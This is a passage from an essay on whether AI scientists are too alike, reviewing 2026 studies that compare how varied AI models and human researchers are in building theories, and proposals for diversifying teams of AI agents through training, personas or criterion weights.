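In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to 25 widely used AI models and 73 people (13 professors and 60 doctoral students). Participants predicted which features of an academic paper, such as its field or the share of its authors who are women, go with discussing racial inequality or gender inequality. For each subject, they chose five of 13 features and three of the 78 possible pairs, and said whether each would make such a discussion more or less likely. They also wrote a theory to explain their predictions and could revise it after seeing the results of a machine-learning analysis of tens of thousands of papers.

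The table compares their predictions with that analysis. A perfect score is 1, and random guesses would average 0. Li and colleagues got the combined scores by averaging everyone's predictions and scoring the result.

| Task | Average person | Average AI model | People combined | AI models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
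| Race, pairs | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
| Gender, pairs | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

The average AI model did as well as the average person or better, except on the last task, where both were more or less guessing. But people gained more from being combined. On the first task, combining raised the people's score by 0.173 and the AI models' score by 0.059, which put the people ahead. This was the only task where the combined scores differed by a statistically significant amount.

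People gained more because they disagreed more. Their predictions and errors were on average 86 percent more varied than those of the AI models. The way Li and colleagues define their scores makes it possible to calculate exactly how much this matters. If n participants have an average score a, and D is their diversity (one minus the average similarity between two participants' predictions), the combined score is

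a / √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)(1 − D))

On the first task, D was 0.511 for the people and 0.243 for the AI models, so combining the predictions multiplied the average score by 1.42 for the people and 1.14 for the models. If the 25 models had been as varied as the people without becoming less accurate, their combined predictions would have scored about 0.583, practically the same as the people's. But variety only multiplies the accuracy participants already have, so combining predictions achieved nothing on the last task, where they had none.

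For Kuhn, a community spreads its risk only if somebody works on the neglected theory, so the written theories are better evidence of that spread than averaged predictions are. When Li and colleagues used software to find clusters of similar explanations, 92 to 100 percent of the AI explanations fell into a single cluster, depending on the task and on whether the models had seen the results. Only 10 to 32 percent of the human explanations did, and the rest were scattered.

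An unusual explanation isn't necessarily good, but it is sometimes right. Only 18 of the 98 participants picked the share of female authors as a predictor of papers on racial inequality, although it was one of the strongest.

Evaluators might make the loss of variety worse. Two senior academics and an AI evaluator preferred the AI theories without knowing who had written each one. The AI evaluator also rated longer theories higher, though they weren't more accurate. If journals and funders judge theories this way, they could favor a narrow group of impressive-looking ones, much as Louis and Dubova's simulated scientists copied colleagues who only seemed successful.

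The study covers one unusual subject, and its fixed format may have suited the AI models. The professors all worked on subjects such as prejudice and inequality, but their theories were about as varied as those of the doctoral students, who came from many disciplines. A group of specialists may therefore be no less varied than a mixed group. Li and colleagues suggest testing whether several people working with one strong AI model do better than one person working with many models.

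### Designing AI researchers to differ

If AI models are too similar, developers could deliberately make them different. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that major discoveries are more likely to come from varied teams of AI agents than from one superintelligent system. A varied team explores more possibilities and is slower to settle on a misleading one. It can include cautious and bold members, whereas a single researcher has to trade reliability against originality. People who think differently often find it hard to work together, but AI agents don't have personal quarrels, so Singer and Garzino Demo expect variety to cause fewer problems in AI teams.

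They describe three ways to vary the agents:

- Developers can increase the randomness with which copies of one model choose their words, so that some copies try options that others miss.
- Users can instruct copies of one model to take different perspectives, such as an economist's and a political theorist's.
- Developers can build the team from models with different training data or different architectures.

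Only the third changes what the agents have learned or how they process it. Singer and Garzino Demo don't think telling a model to criticize its own work is enough, because a critic with the same training will usually have the same gaps, such as missing information about a chemical interaction.

Much of the paper's case rests on studies of human groups and on simulations, including Weisberg and Muldoon's model of mavericks and followers, which has serious problems. The strongest part of the paper is the argument about shared gaps, which doesn't depend on those studies or simulations and also applies to alignment methods that share an assumption.

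An AI system might also spread risk without any disagreement. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. Adam assigned probabilities to competing hypotheses, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and then revised the probabilities. King points out that people usually consider only a few hypotheses at a time, while a machine can keep track of a great many. Such a system could divide its effort deliberately, like the ruler in Kitcher's fable, instead of relying on differences in scientists' temperaments.

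An AI system can only divide its effort among hypotheses it has thought of, and it will divide that effort badly if its probabilities are wrong. If twenty copies of a system all give a hypothesis a 1 percent chance, they may all decide it isn't worth testing. If twenty different systems also average 1 percent, but one gives the hypothesis 20 percent and the rest dismiss it, the one that takes it seriously may well test it. King likewise thinks that diversity among AI scientists won't arise automatically, and that designers should vary their initial beliefs, training data, architectures and methods.

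### Telling one model to use different weightings

Telling copies of one model to weigh the criteria differently would be much cheaper. Twenty copies could then divide between two theories as the scientists in the toy example did, and a laboratory could adjust how much weight each copy gives each criterion to produce the best split.

This works only if the instructions change a model's judgments. The evidence is mixed, and most of it concerns personas, the characters that users tell a model to adopt. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) reports that more varied sets of personas were associated with more varied responses on creativity tests. *Beyond the Hivemind* (2026) cites research suggesting that in heavily trained models, personas change the style of an answer more than the thinking behind it.

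Personas can also exaggerate differences. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas each and had them complete a personality questionnaire. In some models, groups of personas differed by more than 6 standard deviations, whereas a difference of about 2 would be huge among people. A research community made up of such exaggerated personas might be divided, but its members wouldn't necessarily make sensible judgments.

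*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests why personas might help. Each person has only part of the available knowledge, while every copy of a model draws on the same knowledge. A persona could lead a copy to use a particular part of it. The paper predicts that ordinary personas with varied backgrounds will work better than personas of creative people. This would fit Kuhn's view that biography matters, although the study is about ideas for fitness products.

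Using models from different developers may help less than one would expect. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), as described in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), found that different models gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of web text, with similar architectures and methods. In Li and colleagues' study, where the task was to build scientific theories, the 25 models were also much more alike than the people.

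None of these studies tests whether telling a model to give simplicity more weight changes which research it would pursue. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls for more research on whether AI scientists systematically favor certain kinds of ideas. It adds that human communities can become uniform too, since cautious funders tend to reward low-risk proposals. A direct test would be to tell copies of a model to weight the criteria differently, give them the same research proposals, and compare their choices with those of researchers who disagree about the proposals.

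Even if a model followed such instructions perfectly, its copies could all make the same mistake. If it wrongly rates Theory 1 as both more accurate and simpler, all twenty copies will choose Theory 1, however they weight those two criteria. In a human community, somebody might have interpreted simplicity differently and kept working on Theory 2.

In alignment research, the shared mistake could be about AI itself. If a model wrongly predicts how its more capable successors will behave, every copy working on their safety may start from the same error. People can correct this only if some of them still judge the question for themselves.

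Someone also has to choose the weights given to the criteria, so the variation would depend on whoever writes the agents' instructions. A laboratory confident in its own judgment has little reason to tell its agents to disagree with it.
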